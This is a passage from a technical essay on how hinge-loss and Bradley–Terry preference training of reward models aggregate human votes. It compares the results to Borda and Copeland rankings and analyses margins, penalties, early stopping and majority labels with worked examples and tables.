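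The hinge loss does not determine b's score because the votes comparing b with a push it down at a net rate of 2p − 1, and the votes comparing it with c push it up at the same rate. The final score of b therefore depends on the optimisation method. Plain gradient descent from equal scores leaves b where it started while a and c move apart, so b ends up halfway between them. Tatti's tie-breaking rule picks the optimum in which every rank is as low as possible. That optimum is always unique and has the fewest levels, but here it would put b level with c. Two programs that both minimise the loss exactly can therefore place b differently, even though every voter ranks it second.

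With more responses, the majority must be much larger before the full order appears. Suppose a share p ranks m responses from 1 to m and the rest rank them in reverse. If the responses sit in the majority's order, one margin apart, then adding up the balance conditions for the top k shows that the active votes raising this group relative to the others must equal those lowering it.

Each of the k(m − k) pairs with one response in the group and one outside has dissenting votes, and all of these are active, so the downward pull is (1 − p) · k(m − k). Only one of these pairs, the two neighbours on either side of the dividing line, has a gap of exactly δ. The others have larger gaps, so their majority votes no longer count. The upward pull is therefore at most p, and the full order requires

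p ≥ (1 − p) · k(m − k) for every k.

The right side is largest when the line divides the responses in half. The required majority is two thirds for three responses, 80% for four, and 25/26, or about 96%, for ten. Below these levels, the hinge loss has at least one solution with ties, even though the majority is the same size on every pair and has no cycles.

Such ties also occur when votes come from a single underlying quality. Gao and Zhou prove this in the setting with good and bad labels, giving conditions under which the hinge loss ties two items of unequal quality. The conditions hold, for example, when three items have chances of 50%, 55% and 80% of getting a good label. The weight of the votes for one item over another is then the chance that the first has a good label and the second a bad one. With δ = 1, placing both weaker items one margin below the strongest, with scores of 0,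 0 and 1, gives a loss of 0.92, whereas scores of 0, 1 and 2, which rank the items correctly, give a loss of 0.97.

These ties measurably increase ranking errors. In Uematsu and Lee's simulation, good items have values normally distributed around 1 and bad items around −1. The best possible ranking puts a bad item above a good one 7.9% of the time. The hinge optimum does so 8.9% of the time if each tie counts as half an error, and more data does not remove this difference. Both papers show that the Bradley–Terry loss, which has no corner, keeps the right order in this setting.

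Uematsu and Lee also prove that when the hinge optimum is unique, it may tie two items but never ranks the worse one above the better one. This guarantee assumes that all votes reflect one scale of quality, so it fails when people want different things.

### Example 2: a response that divides people

A share p of the voters ranks c > b > x > y, and the rest rank b > x > y > c. All voters agree that b > x > y and disagree only about whether c comes first or last. If p is above 50%, c is the Condorcet winner. When δ = 1 and p is between 40% and 100%, one of the following three lists of scores minimizes the loss.

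| Scores | Loss | At p = 51% | At p = 70% | At p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b 2, c 1, x 1, y 0 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| b 2, c 2, x 1, y 0 | 6 − 5p | 3.45 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| c 3, b 2, x 1, y 0 | 9(1 − p) | 4.41 | 2.70 | 1.80 |

All three lists separate b, x and y by at least one margin, so the unanimous preferences add no loss and the whole loss comes from comparisons with c. In the first list, c is one margin below b, so each person who prefers c has a loss of 2 and the others have none, which adds 2p. The tie between c and x adds 1. Because c is one margin above y, those who prefer c have no loss on that comparison and the others have a loss of 2 each, which adds 2(1 − p). The total is 3 for any p. In the second list, the tie between c and b adds 1, and each person who doesn't prefer c has a loss of 2 on x and 3 on y. In the third list, each of those people has a loss of 2 on b,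 3 on x and 4 on y, and nobody else has any loss.

At 51% the first list wins. Response b comes first, c shares second place with x, and y is last, even though a majority prefers c to all of them. To confirm that no other scores do better, we need a circulation of size 3. One has active weights of

- 0.51 each for c over b and c over x,
- 0.49 each for x over c and y over c,
- 0.24 for b over c and 0.20 for c over y,
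- 0.27 for b over x and 0.29 for x over y.

These weights balance at every response and add up to 3. The weights for b over c, c over y and b over x lie strictly between zero and their vote shares, so each of those gaps must be exactly one margin and the solution is unique. The hinge loss therefore ranks b strictly above c, against the majority. This cannot happen when the votes come from a single scale of quality.

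The same scores remain optimal from p = 40% to p = 60%, so within that range the hinge ranking doesn't depend on which side has the majority. Copeland moves c from last place to first at 50%, because c goes from losing to every other response to beating them all. The hinge moves c level with b only when p passes 60%, and puts c alone in first place when p passes 75%.

For Borda, the net score of c is 3(2p − 1) and that of b is 2 − (2p − 1), so c overtakes b at 75% as well. Below that point, the two rules differ. At 51%, the net Borda scores are 1.98 for b, 0.06 for c, −0.02 for x and −2.02 for y, so Borda ranks c just ahead of x, whereas the hinge ties them. Between 60% and 75%, Borda ranks b alone in first place, whereas the hinge ties b and c.

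The shared threshold of 75% comes from the number of responses. We can replace b, x and y with k responses that everyone ranks in the same order, and keep c first for a share p of people and last for the rest. When c is alone at the top, exactly one margin δ above b, the people who rank c last pull it down in all k comparisons, with a total force of k(1 − p). The people who rank c first can pull it up only in the comparison with b, with a force of at most p, because c already exceeds their margin in the others. So c can stay on top only if p is at least k/(k + 1), which is 75% for k = 3. Setting the net Borda scores of b and c equal gives the same fraction.

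c needs just over 50% to beat b when b is its only rival, two thirds when x is added, and 90% when there are nine such rivals. Adding responses that everyone thinks are worse than b therefore makes it harder for c to beat b, even though nobody's opinion of b or c has changed. A developer can reverse the order of the two best responses by sampling more weak ones for each prompt. Borda is known for this dependence, and the hinge shares it. Copeland does not, at least in this example, because c beats every rival whenever p is above one half.

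The exact match with Borda is specific to this pattern of votes. In Example 1, Borda ranks a alone in first place as soon as p exceeds 50%, but minimizing the hinge loss guarantees this only once p exceeds two thirds.

### When every vote is nearly even

At the opposite extreme from unanimity, people are closely divided on every pair of responses. The hinge rule then has a simple form, which we can derive for any number of responses.

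As long as every gap lies between −δ and δ, the loss on each pair is δ − (2p(i,j) − 1) · (s(i) − s(j)), as in the single-pair calculation. Adding this up over all pairs and collecting the terms for each response gives

L = constant − Σ s(i) · B(i),

where B(i) is the net Borda score of response i. Shift the scores so that the lowest is 0. To minimise L while keeping the gaps within δ, every response with a positive net Borda score should go to δ, and every response with a negative one to 0. A response with a net Borda score of exactly zero can go anywhere in between.

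We still need to check that a gap wider than δ would not reduce the loss further. A wider gap increases the loss from the minority's votes, which are almost half of the total here, while the leads in votes that could make a wider gap reduce the loss are small. The balance condition makes this comparison exact.

Let u be a response in the upper tier and l one in the lower tier. The gap between them is δ, so the votes for u over l may be only partly active. Call the inactive part e(u,l) = p(u,l) − w(u,l). Rearranging the balance condition at u shows that its inactive parts must add up to B(u). Those at l must likewise add up to −B(l). Since all net Borda scores sum to zero, the positive ones have the same total, T, as the negative ones without their sign. The choice

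e(u,l) = B(u) · |B(l)| / T

therefore satisfies every condition, provided that it does not exceed the available vote share p(u,l). It is never larger than B(u). If no pair has a lead 2p − 1 larger than η, then B(u) is at most (m − 1)η, while p(u,l) is at least (1 − η)/2. So the two tiers are optimal whenever η is at most 1/(2m − 1), which means that no majority exceeds m/(2m − 1). That is 60% for three responses, 57% for four and just under 53% for ten. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, since Example 1 has a two-tier solution up to two thirds.

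Near an even split, then, the hinge is a coarse version of Borda that keeps only the sign of each net score. A Condorcet winner always lands in the upper tier, because every term in its net score is positive, but it may share that tier with many others. For other pairs, the hinge can reverse the majority preference. One example has four responses with the majority ranking v > x > y > z, where 55% prefer v to x, 55% prefer y to z, and every other majority is 51%.

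| Response | Net Borda score | Copeland score | Hinge score, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.14 | 3 | 1 |
| x | −0.06 | 2 | 0 |
| y | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| z | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |

Minimizing the hinge loss puts y a full margin above x, although 51% prefer x to y. These scores give a loss of 5.80. Putting v and x in the upper tier would give 5.92, and the majority ranking with one margin between adjacent responses would give 7.68. The hinge loss can therefore contradict a majority even when, as here, no vote is close to unanimous and the majorities contain no cycle.

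More tiers appear as majorities widen. Letizia, Barucca and Lillo (2018), in *Resolution of ranking hierarchies in directed networks*, studied how fast this happens for agony. They generated random networks whose nodes belong to ordered classes of equal size, with one probability for links that point up the hierarchy and a lower one for links that point down or stay within a class. With 32 classes, the ranking with the least agony recovers the original classes only when downward links are rare. As downward links become more common, merging neighbouring classes lowers the agony, and the best number of classes falls to two as downward links become nearly as numerous as upward ones.

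Their formula for the agony of merged classes can also be used to estimate the number of tiers when votes are combined. Suppose many responses have one common majority order, with the same majority share p on every pair. If all tiers must be the same size, the loss is smallest with about √(3p/(1 − p) − 1) tiers, which is roughly two at 60%, three at 75%, five at 90% and seventeen at 99%. These figures are approximate because the true optimum can have smaller tiers at the top and bottom. Still, if nine people in ten agreed on every pair among a hundred responses, the responses would receive only a handful of distinct scores, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss would give each response its own.

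## Choosing the margin and the penalty

Without a penalty, the margin δ sets the spacing of the scores but doesn't affect the ranking. However, the ranking SVM includes a penalty by definition, and most neural training restrains the scores in some other way. With a penalty, the margin does affect the ranking, and raising either the margin or the penalty far enough turns the hinge rule into Borda.

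### Only the product λδ affects the ranking

With free scores, the objective for one prompt is

Σ p(i,j) · max(0, δ − (s(i) − s(j))) + (λ/2) · Σ s(i)².

Now measure each score in margins, writing s(i) = δ · t(i). Every hinge term then contains a factor δ and the penalty contains δ², so the objective equals

δ × [ Σ p(i,j) · max(0, 1 − (t(i) − t(j))) + (λδ/2) · Σ t(i)² ].

The factor δ in front of the brackets does not change where the minimum is. Inside the brackets, λ and δ appear only as a product, so λδ determines every t(i) and therefore the ranking. With λ = 0, the margin drops out of the brackets and only converts t(i) into s(i). A margin of 1 with λ = 0.5 gives the same ranking as a margin of 10 with λ = 0.05, but its scores are a tenth of the size.

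Raising the margin from 1 to 10 without changing λ therefore makes the penalty effectively ten times stronger. This is easy to overlook because a larger margin seems to require larger differences between scores.

The unit of the scores can still matter after training. In the second stage of RLHF, developers usually maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution has moved from where it started. Doubling every score then has the same effect as halving β. In *Llama 2* (2023), a report on its openly released chat models, Meta describes rescaling the reward scores to a standard spread before this stage, which cancels the unit. SLiC-HF has no such step, so a gap of δ between the scores of two texts makes one e^δ times as probable as the other.

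### When the hinge computes Borda exactly

If no gap exceeds δ, the hinge loss on each pair is a straight line, and the objective is

constant − Σ s(i) · B(i) + (λ/2) · Σ s(i)²,

where B(i) is the net Borda score. Setting the derivative with respect to s(i) to zero gives

s(i) = B(i)/λ.

This solution is consistent with the assumption as long as its widest gap, (highest B − lowest B)/λ, is at most δ. The condition is therefore

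λδ ≥ highest net Borda score − lowest net Borda score.

The penalty makes the convex objective strictly convex, so only one list of scores minimizes it. Under this condition, the hinge loss ranks by Borda, and its scores are proportional to net Borda scores. The Bradley–Terry loss also ranks by Borda, but its scores need not be proportional to net Borda scores.

In the profile from the previous section, everyone agrees that b > x > y, while 51% of people put c first and 49% put it last. The net Borda scores run from −2.02 for y to 1.98 for b, a difference of 4, so any λδ of 4 or more gives exact Borda. For a ranking SVM with δ = 1 and one indicator feature per response, λ = 1/C, so any C of 1/4 or less gives exact Borda.

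That limit on C assumes that each pair has a total weight of one. If the program instead sums over n votes per pair, the loss is n times as large and the limit falls to 1/(4n), or 0.0025 with a hundred voters. C = 1 is then far too large to reproduce Borda exactly, and the result is close to the unpenalised one.

As λδ rises from 0 to 4, the scores change in stages. The balance condition now includes the penalty, so at the minimum the votes' upward force on a response minus their downward force equals λ · s(i). Solving this for different values of λδ gives these scores, in units of δ.

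| λδ | b | c | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 0.96 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.98 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 0.495 | 0.015 | −0.005 | −0.505 |
| 8 | 0.248 | 0.008 | −0.003 | −0.253 |

The first row is the unpenalised solution, shifted to sum to zero. It remains the solution under a weak penalty because the forces at the corners of the hinge can adjust. To hold y at −δ, the votes must push it down with a net force of λδ. The votes for x over y can supply at most 1, and those for c over y at most 0.45, since any more would upset the balance at c. The votes for y over c push up with 0.49, so the net downward force is at most 0.96.

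Beyond that point, c moves ahead of x and the order matches Borda's, b > c > x > y, although the scores become proportional to the Borda scores only at 4. The Condorcet winner, c, does not come first at any penalty strength.

The five-voter example behaves similarly. a and b tie until λδ reaches 1.2, b leads from there on, and the scores are exactly Borda's from λδ = 2. In Example 1, which has two opposite rankings, any positive penalty puts b halfway between a and c. The hinge alone did not determine b's position for narrow majorities.

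With m responses, a net Borda score lies between −(m − 1) and m − 1, so a λδ of 2(m − 1) is always enough to get Borda, even without computing the votes first. That is 2 for a single pair, 6 for four responses and 18 for ten.

A much smaller λδ is often enough. In the earlier example with majorities of 51% and 55%, the net scores range only from −0.14 to 0.14, so a λδ of 0.28 gives exact Borda. Since a training run normally uses one margin and one penalty for all prompts, it can apply Borda to prompts on which people are closely divided and something nearer the unpenalised rule to prompts with lopsided votes.

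van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a more general version for ordinary classification. They call the straight-line loss "unhinged", and show that a support vector machine has the same solution as this loss once λ is at least R², where R is the greatest length of any feature vector. Their loss is an average and their margin is 1, so for other margins the condition is λδ ≥ R². A comparison between two indicator features has R² = 2. With four responses, averaging over the six pairs divides the loss by six, so the condition in the units used here is λδ ≥ 12. This is a safe figure, and three times what the 51% profile needs.

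The advantage of their theorem is that it covers shared features. If Φ(i) is the feature vector of response i, the weights come out as (1/λ) · Σ B(i)Φ(i), and the score of response k is

s(k) = (1/λ) · Σ B(i) · Φ(i)·Φ(k).

Each response's score is thus a sum of all the responses' net Borda scores, weighted by how similar their features are to its own. A response that resembles several popular ones can rank above one with a higher net Borda score, so a strong penalty guarantees the Borda ranking only when each response's score can be set independently.

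van Rooyen and colleagues were interested in random labelling errors. If every label has a chance ρ of being flipped, each lead 2p − 1 shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ, and so do all net Borda scores, which leaves their order unchanged. On a small artificial dataset with 20% of labels flipped, the hinge with almost no penalty misclassified 21% of cases on average, and the straight-line loss none. The price can be accuracy on clean data: on one of their real datasets without added noise, the straight-line loss had an error rate of 19%, compared with 5% for the hinge.

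They also prove that, with a strong enough penalty, the solution for any smooth, decreasing convex loss comes as close as we like to the same solution, up to scale. This happens because the penalty keeps the gaps near zero, where only the slope of the loss at zero matters. A developer who penalises heavily therefore has little to gain from choosing between the hinge and Bradley–Terry.

### Effects on split and unanimous pairs

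For a prompt with only two responses, we can choose λδ by deciding which sizes of majority should produce different gaps. Under the single-pair formula, the gap equals the full margin for any vote share of ½ + λδ/4 or more. At λδ = 0.04, a 51% majority already gets the same gap as a unanimous one. The gap keeps growing up to a 60% majority at λδ = 0.4, and up to a 90% majority at 1.6. At 2 or more, it grows all the way to unanimity, where it is fifty times the gap for a 51% majority.

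When there are several responses, a weak penalty preserves the hinge's unequal treatment of unanimous and split pairs. If λδ is above the exact-Borda threshold, no vote drops out of the loss, so each unanimous comparison keeps its full weight.

A unanimous pair also keeps a minimum gap in that case. Suppose everyone has a complete ranking and prefers i to j. Anyone who prefers j to a third response k also prefers i to k, so i does at least as well as j against every k. The direct comparison adds 1 to B(i) and takes 1 from B(j), so B(i) − B(j) is at least 2 and the gap is at least 2/λ.

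Split pairs have no such protection, because their order depends mostly on the other comparisons. In the 51% profile, b is 1.92/λ ahead of c, although a majority prefers c to b. The same majority prefers c to x, and c is 0.08/λ ahead of x.

### Weight decay, early stopping and reference models

Neural networks are rarely trained with a penalty on the scores themselves. They usually use weight decay instead, which shrinks the network's parameters. If the scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, weight decay is the same as the ranking SVM's penalty, and the formula for s(k) above applies. In a deep network, how much a given amount of decay limits the gaps between scores depends on the architecture and the data, so the formulas show which way a change will push the ranking but not the value at which the order changes.

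Early stopping comes closer to the penalty, and the single-pair result extends to several responses. With plain gradient descent from equal scores, the score of response i changes at the constant rate B(i) as long as every gap is below δ. After a training time T it is T · B(i), which is exact Borda with 1/T in place of λ. This lasts until the widest gap reaches the margin, at

T = δ / (highest B − lowest B).

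For the 51% profile, this value is 0.25 when the margin is 1, and 5 when the margin is 20, which Liu and colleagues usually chose for their version of SLiC. A short training run with a large margin therefore tends to give the Borda result, regardless of the result the hinge loss would give at convergence.

After this point, early stopping and the penalty give different scores. At T = 0.5 the gap between b and y has grown to 1.5 margins, while the penalty with λδ = 2 keeps it at exactly 1.

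Short training runs are normal in practice. Meta's developers trained the *Llama 2* reward models for a single pass over the data because longer training led to overfitting. When Zhao and colleagues applied SLiC directly to human comparisons, the loss kept falling while the summaries kept getting longer. They used a separate ranking model to pick the best checkpoint. The choice of checkpoint was therefore part of the voting rule, because it determined how many comparisons had reached their margin.

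SLiC's cross-entropy term limits gaps less reliably than a penalty on scores. Suppose the model could set the unnormalised log-probability of each complete text separately. Minimising the term −κ · log P(y_ref|x) would then raise this value for the reference text and lower it for every other text k at a rate of κ · P(k|x). If neither of the compared responses is the reference text, the value of the more probable one falls faster, which narrows its lead. But a long response has a tiny probability, so this effect is tiny and the gap still goes to δ. If the reference text is the preferred response, the term widens the gap.

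In a real network, imitating the reference text also affects other texts through shared parameters, and most of the restraint probably comes from this effect. The choice of reference text made little difference to Zhao and colleagues' results. Using the same ranking model to choose pairs and judge results, they found that their system beat the human-written summaries 86.2% of the time when it imitated those summaries and 85.5% when it imitated its own best candidates. They also report that a KL term performed about as well as cross-entropy in earlier work.

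A KL term resembles the penalty more closely. For small changes, it is about half the variance of the log-ratios log[P(y|x)/P_ref(y|x)], with each response weighted by its probability under the reference model. If no gap exceeds the margin and the term has weight κ, the log-ratio of response i is B(i)/(κ · P_ref(i)), up to a constant that all responses share. The log-ratio of a rare response therefore changes more than that of a common one with the same net Borda score, so the order can differ from Borda's. DPO and the later variant of SLiC measure scores as log-ratios, which sets where the scores start but does not penalize moving away from that point.

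The margin has no standard value, and evidence from a related method suggests that it cannot have one. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces the weight of a comparison once a relative version of the gap passes a threshold ξ, similar to the hinge, which drops a comparison entirely once the gap passes the margin. The paper sets ξ from the distribution of gaps in the data, using the 95th percentile for a dataset with small gaps and the 99.9th for one with large gaps. Using the 99.9th percentile on the first dataset sharply worsened the results and produced repetitive text, and using the 95th on the second weakened the results.

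### Margins that grow with agreement

With a fixed margin and a weak penalty, a pair with a 51% majority and a unanimous pair end with the same gap. Making the margin depend on the vote fixes this. Suppose every vote on a pair has the margin δ · (2p − 1), where p is the majority's share. The rest of the single-pair calculation stays the same, so the best gap equals the new margin, which is 0.02δ at 51%, 0.8δ at 90% and δ at 100%. Unlike a strong penalty, this margin distinguishes narrow from wide majorities without shrinking the unanimous pair's gap.

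When several responses are compared, such margins can change the ranking. In the five-voter example with δ = 1, the margins are 0.2 between a and b, 0.2 between a and c, and 1 between b and c. The loss is smallest when b scores 1, a scores 0.8 and c scores 0.

| Scores of a, b, c | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.8, 1, 0 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.68 |
| 1.2, 1, 0 | 0.72 |

Where the fixed-margin hinge gave a tie, the scores now follow the Borda order, which ranks b above a even though 60% prefer a to b. In the 51% profile, the scores become 2 for b, 1.02 for c, 1 for x and 0 for y, which is again the Borda order. Two examples don't prove a general rule, but the pattern makes sense, because shrinking the margins of narrow majorities reduces their influence on the scores and lets wide majorities decide more of the ranking. Agreement-based margins are therefore a poor choice for someone who wants every majority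 to count equally.

With a squared loss the connection is exact. *VPO* (2024) uses the number of votes for each response to adapt several training methods. One of them is IPO, which pulls the gap in every comparison towards a single fixed value, 1/(2β). In the vote-based version, the target is proportional to the strength of the preference and reaches 1/(2β) only at its maximum. With free scores, equally many comparisons and targets of (2p(i,j) − 1)/(2β), the derivative for response i is zero when

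m · s(i) = B(i)/(2β),

if the scores sum to zero. Every score is then proportional to its net Borda score, with no penalty needed.

Vote shares from a handful of people are unreliable, which limits every method that uses them. If only one person has judged a pair, the observed agreement is always 100%. *VPO* therefore replaces the raw share with a Bayesian estimate. With a symmetric prior, this estimate treats one vote out of one as weaker evidence than ten out of ten.

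Developers can also use agreement to weight the loss. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is, then gives every comparison an agreement score, from 0 when the reliable annotators are evenly divided to 1 when they are unanimous. It excludes tie votes because they usually express indifference rather than opposition. It then multiplies each comparison's DPO loss by its score. With a hinge loss, the same weighting would change the size of a comparison's gradient but not its target, so an isolated 51% pair would still reach δ, but more slowly. A margin scaled by agreement would stop it at 0.02δ.

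### Margins that grow with stated strength

Strength of preference differs from agreement. People may all find one answer slightly better, or they may split evenly while each side feels strongly. Most published work on adaptive margins uses strength, largely because many datasets contain ratings but few contain repeated votes.

*Llama 2* is the best-known case of setting the margin by how strongly annotators preferred a response. Annotators chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and the reward model's loss was −log σ(gap − m), with a larger margin m for a stronger rating. The margin ranged from 0 to 1 in the small version and from 0 to 3 in the large version. On more than a million comparisons, the margin had a modest effect on the helpfulness model's accuracy.

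| Accuracy (%) | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margin also pushed the scores towards two extremes, especially with the larger margin, and the report warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this shift. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta dropped the margin term for the next generation because the improvement diminished as the data grew. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that most developers still reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected response.

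A margin inside the Bradley–Terry loss works differently from a hinge margin, because the loss never reaches zero. Putting m = 3 on every vote of a 60–40 pair raises the best gap from 0.41 to about 2.3, while a unanimous pair still has no finite best gap. If Llama 2's scale were copied into a hinge, pairs with the lowest grade would have a margin of zero, and the hinge would no longer favour the majority on those pairs.

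Suppose each voter's own rating sets the margin of that voter's hinge, and 51% of people find i slightly better, with a margin of 1, while 49% find j significantly better, with a margin of 3. Every vote is active for gaps between −3 and 1, so the net pull is 0.02 towards i and the best gap is 1 in favour of i. The minority's larger margin raises the loss, but the best gap is the same as it would be if their margin were also 1.

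Ratings within the majority do affect the gap. If half of each side says "slightly" and half says "significantly", the gap exceeds 1 only when the majority's "significantly" raters outnumber the whole minority, which requires p to exceed two thirds. The gap is 1 for smaller majorities and 3 for larger ones. Individual ratings restore some of the difference between a 51% and a 100% majority, but only as a single jump at two thirds.

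Multiplying the loss by the rating reverses the result in the first example. The total weight is then 0.51 × 1 = 0.51 for i and 0.49 × 3 = 1.47 for j, so j wins. A developer needs weights if strong minority preferences should be able to outweigh mild majority ones, and margins if the majority should prevail on each pair, with strength affecting only the size of its lead.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared both approaches with a third. Their method starts from a judgment of which of two preferences is stronger, and uses the model's current gap on the weaker one as the margin for the stronger one, up to a cap. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from language models, and measured how often its answers beat those of a model trained without a margin.

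| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Win rate against no margin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2 | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 |
| Margin from the scores | 71.9 | 61.3 |
| Loss multiplied by score difference | 72.1 | 53.7 |
| Inferred margins, random pairs of preferences | 71.1 | 62.4 |
| Inferred margins, each preference equally represented | 80.0 | 57.8 |

Adaptive margins produced better answers than a fixed one, but the difference between margins taken from the scores and those inferred from random pairs is within the reported uncertainty. The method in the last row has by far the highest accuracy but a lower win rate than two of the other adaptive methods. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the method doing better on weak preferences and worse on strong ones. The judge, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, agreed with GPT-4.1-mini only 69% of the time. Because the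 preferences came from aggregated model scores, the experiment gives no direct evidence about disagreement between people.

Collecting ratings is expensive, so several methods take the margin from a model instead. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) measured preference strength with reward models and found that on pairs with a strong preference, the margin alone helped only slightly because the differences were already large. The margin worked better with soft labels, which replace a label of 0 or 1 with a value in between. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) uses the reward model's own confidence to set the margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) scales the gap that a reward model assigns to a pair up or down, then trains the language model towards the scaled gap.

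A margin taken from a reward model's gaps can carry only as much information about disagreement as the model does. If the model was trained with a hinge loss and little penalty, its gaps on two-response prompts do not reflect the size of the majority, so the margins would not reflect it either.

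## Choosing the labels: every vote, the majority label, or one vote per pair

The margin and the penalty act only on the comparisons in the dataset, so the ranking also depends on how the developers turned votes into labels. Write q(i,j) for the weight that the loss puts on i being better than j. Developers usually set it in one of three ways:

- with every vote, q(i,j) is the vote share p(i,j);
- with majority labels, q(i,j) is 1 if more than half of the people prefer i to j, and 0 if fewer than half do;
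- with one vote per pair, q(i,j) is 1 if the one person asked prefers i, and 0 otherwise.

In each case q(i,j) + q(j,i) = 1, so the earlier calculations still hold with q in place of p.

The choice of labels changes the result for the five voters from the background section, three of whom rank a > b > c and two b > c > a. When every vote counts, the hinge loss ties a and b if there is no penalty and puts b first if the penalty is strong. The Bradley–Terry loss also puts b first. Under majority labels, both losses put a first, with or without the penalty. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* uses the same votes, with colours in place of responses, and calls Borda's choice counterintuitive because three of the five people rank another colour first.

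### Majority labels with the Bradley–Terry loss

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the Bradley–Terry loss on majority labels, a method it calls Copeland RLHF, ranks responses by Copeland score. The proof follows the one for Borda, which sets each response's predicted wins equal to its actual wins, but replaces the vote shares with weights q(i,j). It needs only that q(i,j) + q(j,i) is the same for every pair. With majority labels, the weights for response i add up to the number of responses it beats, which is its Copeland score.

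Copeland RLHF therefore satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always ranks a Condorcet winner first. It also satisfies Pareto optimality when everyone has a complete ranking. If everyone prefers i to k, then i beats k and every response that k beats, so i's Copeland score is at least one higher.

But the proof has a gap in the cases that matter most. It sets the derivative of the loss to zero, which assumes that the loss has a minimum. A Condorcet winner among m responses has m − 1 wins, and its predicted wins reach m − 1 only if its score is infinitely far above the others, so the loss has no minimum. The same problem arises whenever the majorities form a ranking.

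Any penalty on squared scores gives the loss a minimum without changing the order, as in the Borda case. Without a penalty, suppose the scores start equal and gradient descent takes small steps. The score of i then changes at the rate w(i) + ½ − f(s(i)), where w(i) is its Copeland score and f is the increasing function from the Borda proof. If two responses have the same score, the one with more wins rises faster, so it never falls behind and the Copeland order holds throughout training.

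These results also explain an apparent conflict between two papers. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens training a reward model to computing Copeland winners, whereas *Jackpot!* describes it as Borda. The Copeland description fits a dataset with majority labels, and the Borda description fits one that keeps every vote.

A tied vote has no majority label. If the developers drop the pair, its weights no longer add up to 1 and the proof fails. If they instead give each response a weight of ½, the proof holds, and the tie counts as half a win for each.

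### Majority labels with the hinge loss

With majority labels, each pair contributes one hinge term, max(0, δ − gap), where the gap is the majority winner's score minus the loser's. We derive the resulting rule for free scores in three steps, starting without a penalty.

Suppose the majorities form a ranking of m responses. Scoring them (m − 1)δ, (m − 2)δ and so on down to 0, from first to last, puts every winner at least δ ahead, so the loss is zero. The loss is zero only if every winner leads by at least δ, so every optimal list of scores follows the majority order, although the gaps can be wider than δ.

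With majority labels, the size of the majority no longer matters. Suppose people hold two opposite rankings of ten responses. If every vote counts, the hinge guarantees the majority's full order only when the majority exceeds about 96%, whereas with majority labels 51% is enough. In the earlier profile where 51% of people put c first and 49% put it last, c now comes first instead of tying for second.

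Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. As in any cycle of three votes, the losses add up to at least 3δ. The sum is exactly 3δ whenever no winner's score exceeds the loser's by more than δ.

| Scores of a, b, c (in units of δ) | Loss on a over b | Loss on b over c | Loss on c over a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | δ | δ | δ | 3δ |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 3δ | 3δ |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5δ | 1.5δ | 0 | 3δ |

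Equal scores, the ranking a > b > c and the ranking c > b > a can all have the same hinge loss, even though c > b > a contradicts two of the three majorities. By symmetry, all six orders can reach the minimum. Under Copeland, by contrast, each response has one win, so all three tie. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss also gives them equal scores.

The hinge result therefore depends on where training starts. If all the scores start within a margin of each other, each response's one win raises its score as much as its one loss lowers it, so the scores do not move. A model trained with SLiC would then keep the order it had before training. Any penalty, however weak, makes the three scores equal wherever training starts.

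Cycles among other responses do not affect a Condorcet winner. It wins every pairwise majority vote, so raising its score never increases the loss, and without a penalty it leads every other response by at least δ. Likewise, if every response in a group beats every response outside it, each member leads every outside response by at least δ when there is no penalty. Majority cycles can leave the order undetermined only among the responses in them.

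The last step is to make the penalty strong enough that no gap exceeds the margin. The exact Borda result from the previous section then holds with q in place of p, which gives

s(i) = (wins of i − losses of i) / λ.

If no vote is tied, wins and losses add up to m − 1, so the scores follow the Copeland order exactly. As before, a λδ of 2(m − 1) is always enough. At this strength, the hinge ranks by Borda if the dataset keeps every vote and by Copeland if it keeps majority labels.

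Intermediate penalties are less reliable. Take four responses whose majorities form a ranking. The balance condition gives these scores, in units of δ.

| λδ | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.5 |

At λδ = 1, the second and third responses tie, even though a majority prefers the second, and their scores are nearly equal at nearby values. But no penalty can reverse two responses when the majorities form a ranking. Suppose k scored higher than i although i is above k in the majority ranking. Their direct comparison would push i up and k down. In comparisons with other responses, i would be further from its margin than k in wins and closer to it in losses, so the net upward push from these comparisons would be at least as strong on i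 as on k. At the optimum, the net push on each response equals λ times its score, so i would have the higher score, contradicting the assumption.

### Majority labels when responses share features

The guarantees for free scores only partly carry over to models that compute scores from features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the case where every score is a weighted sum of features. They show that losses that count every vote, including the hinge, fail both pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality here. They then replace the votes with majority labels.

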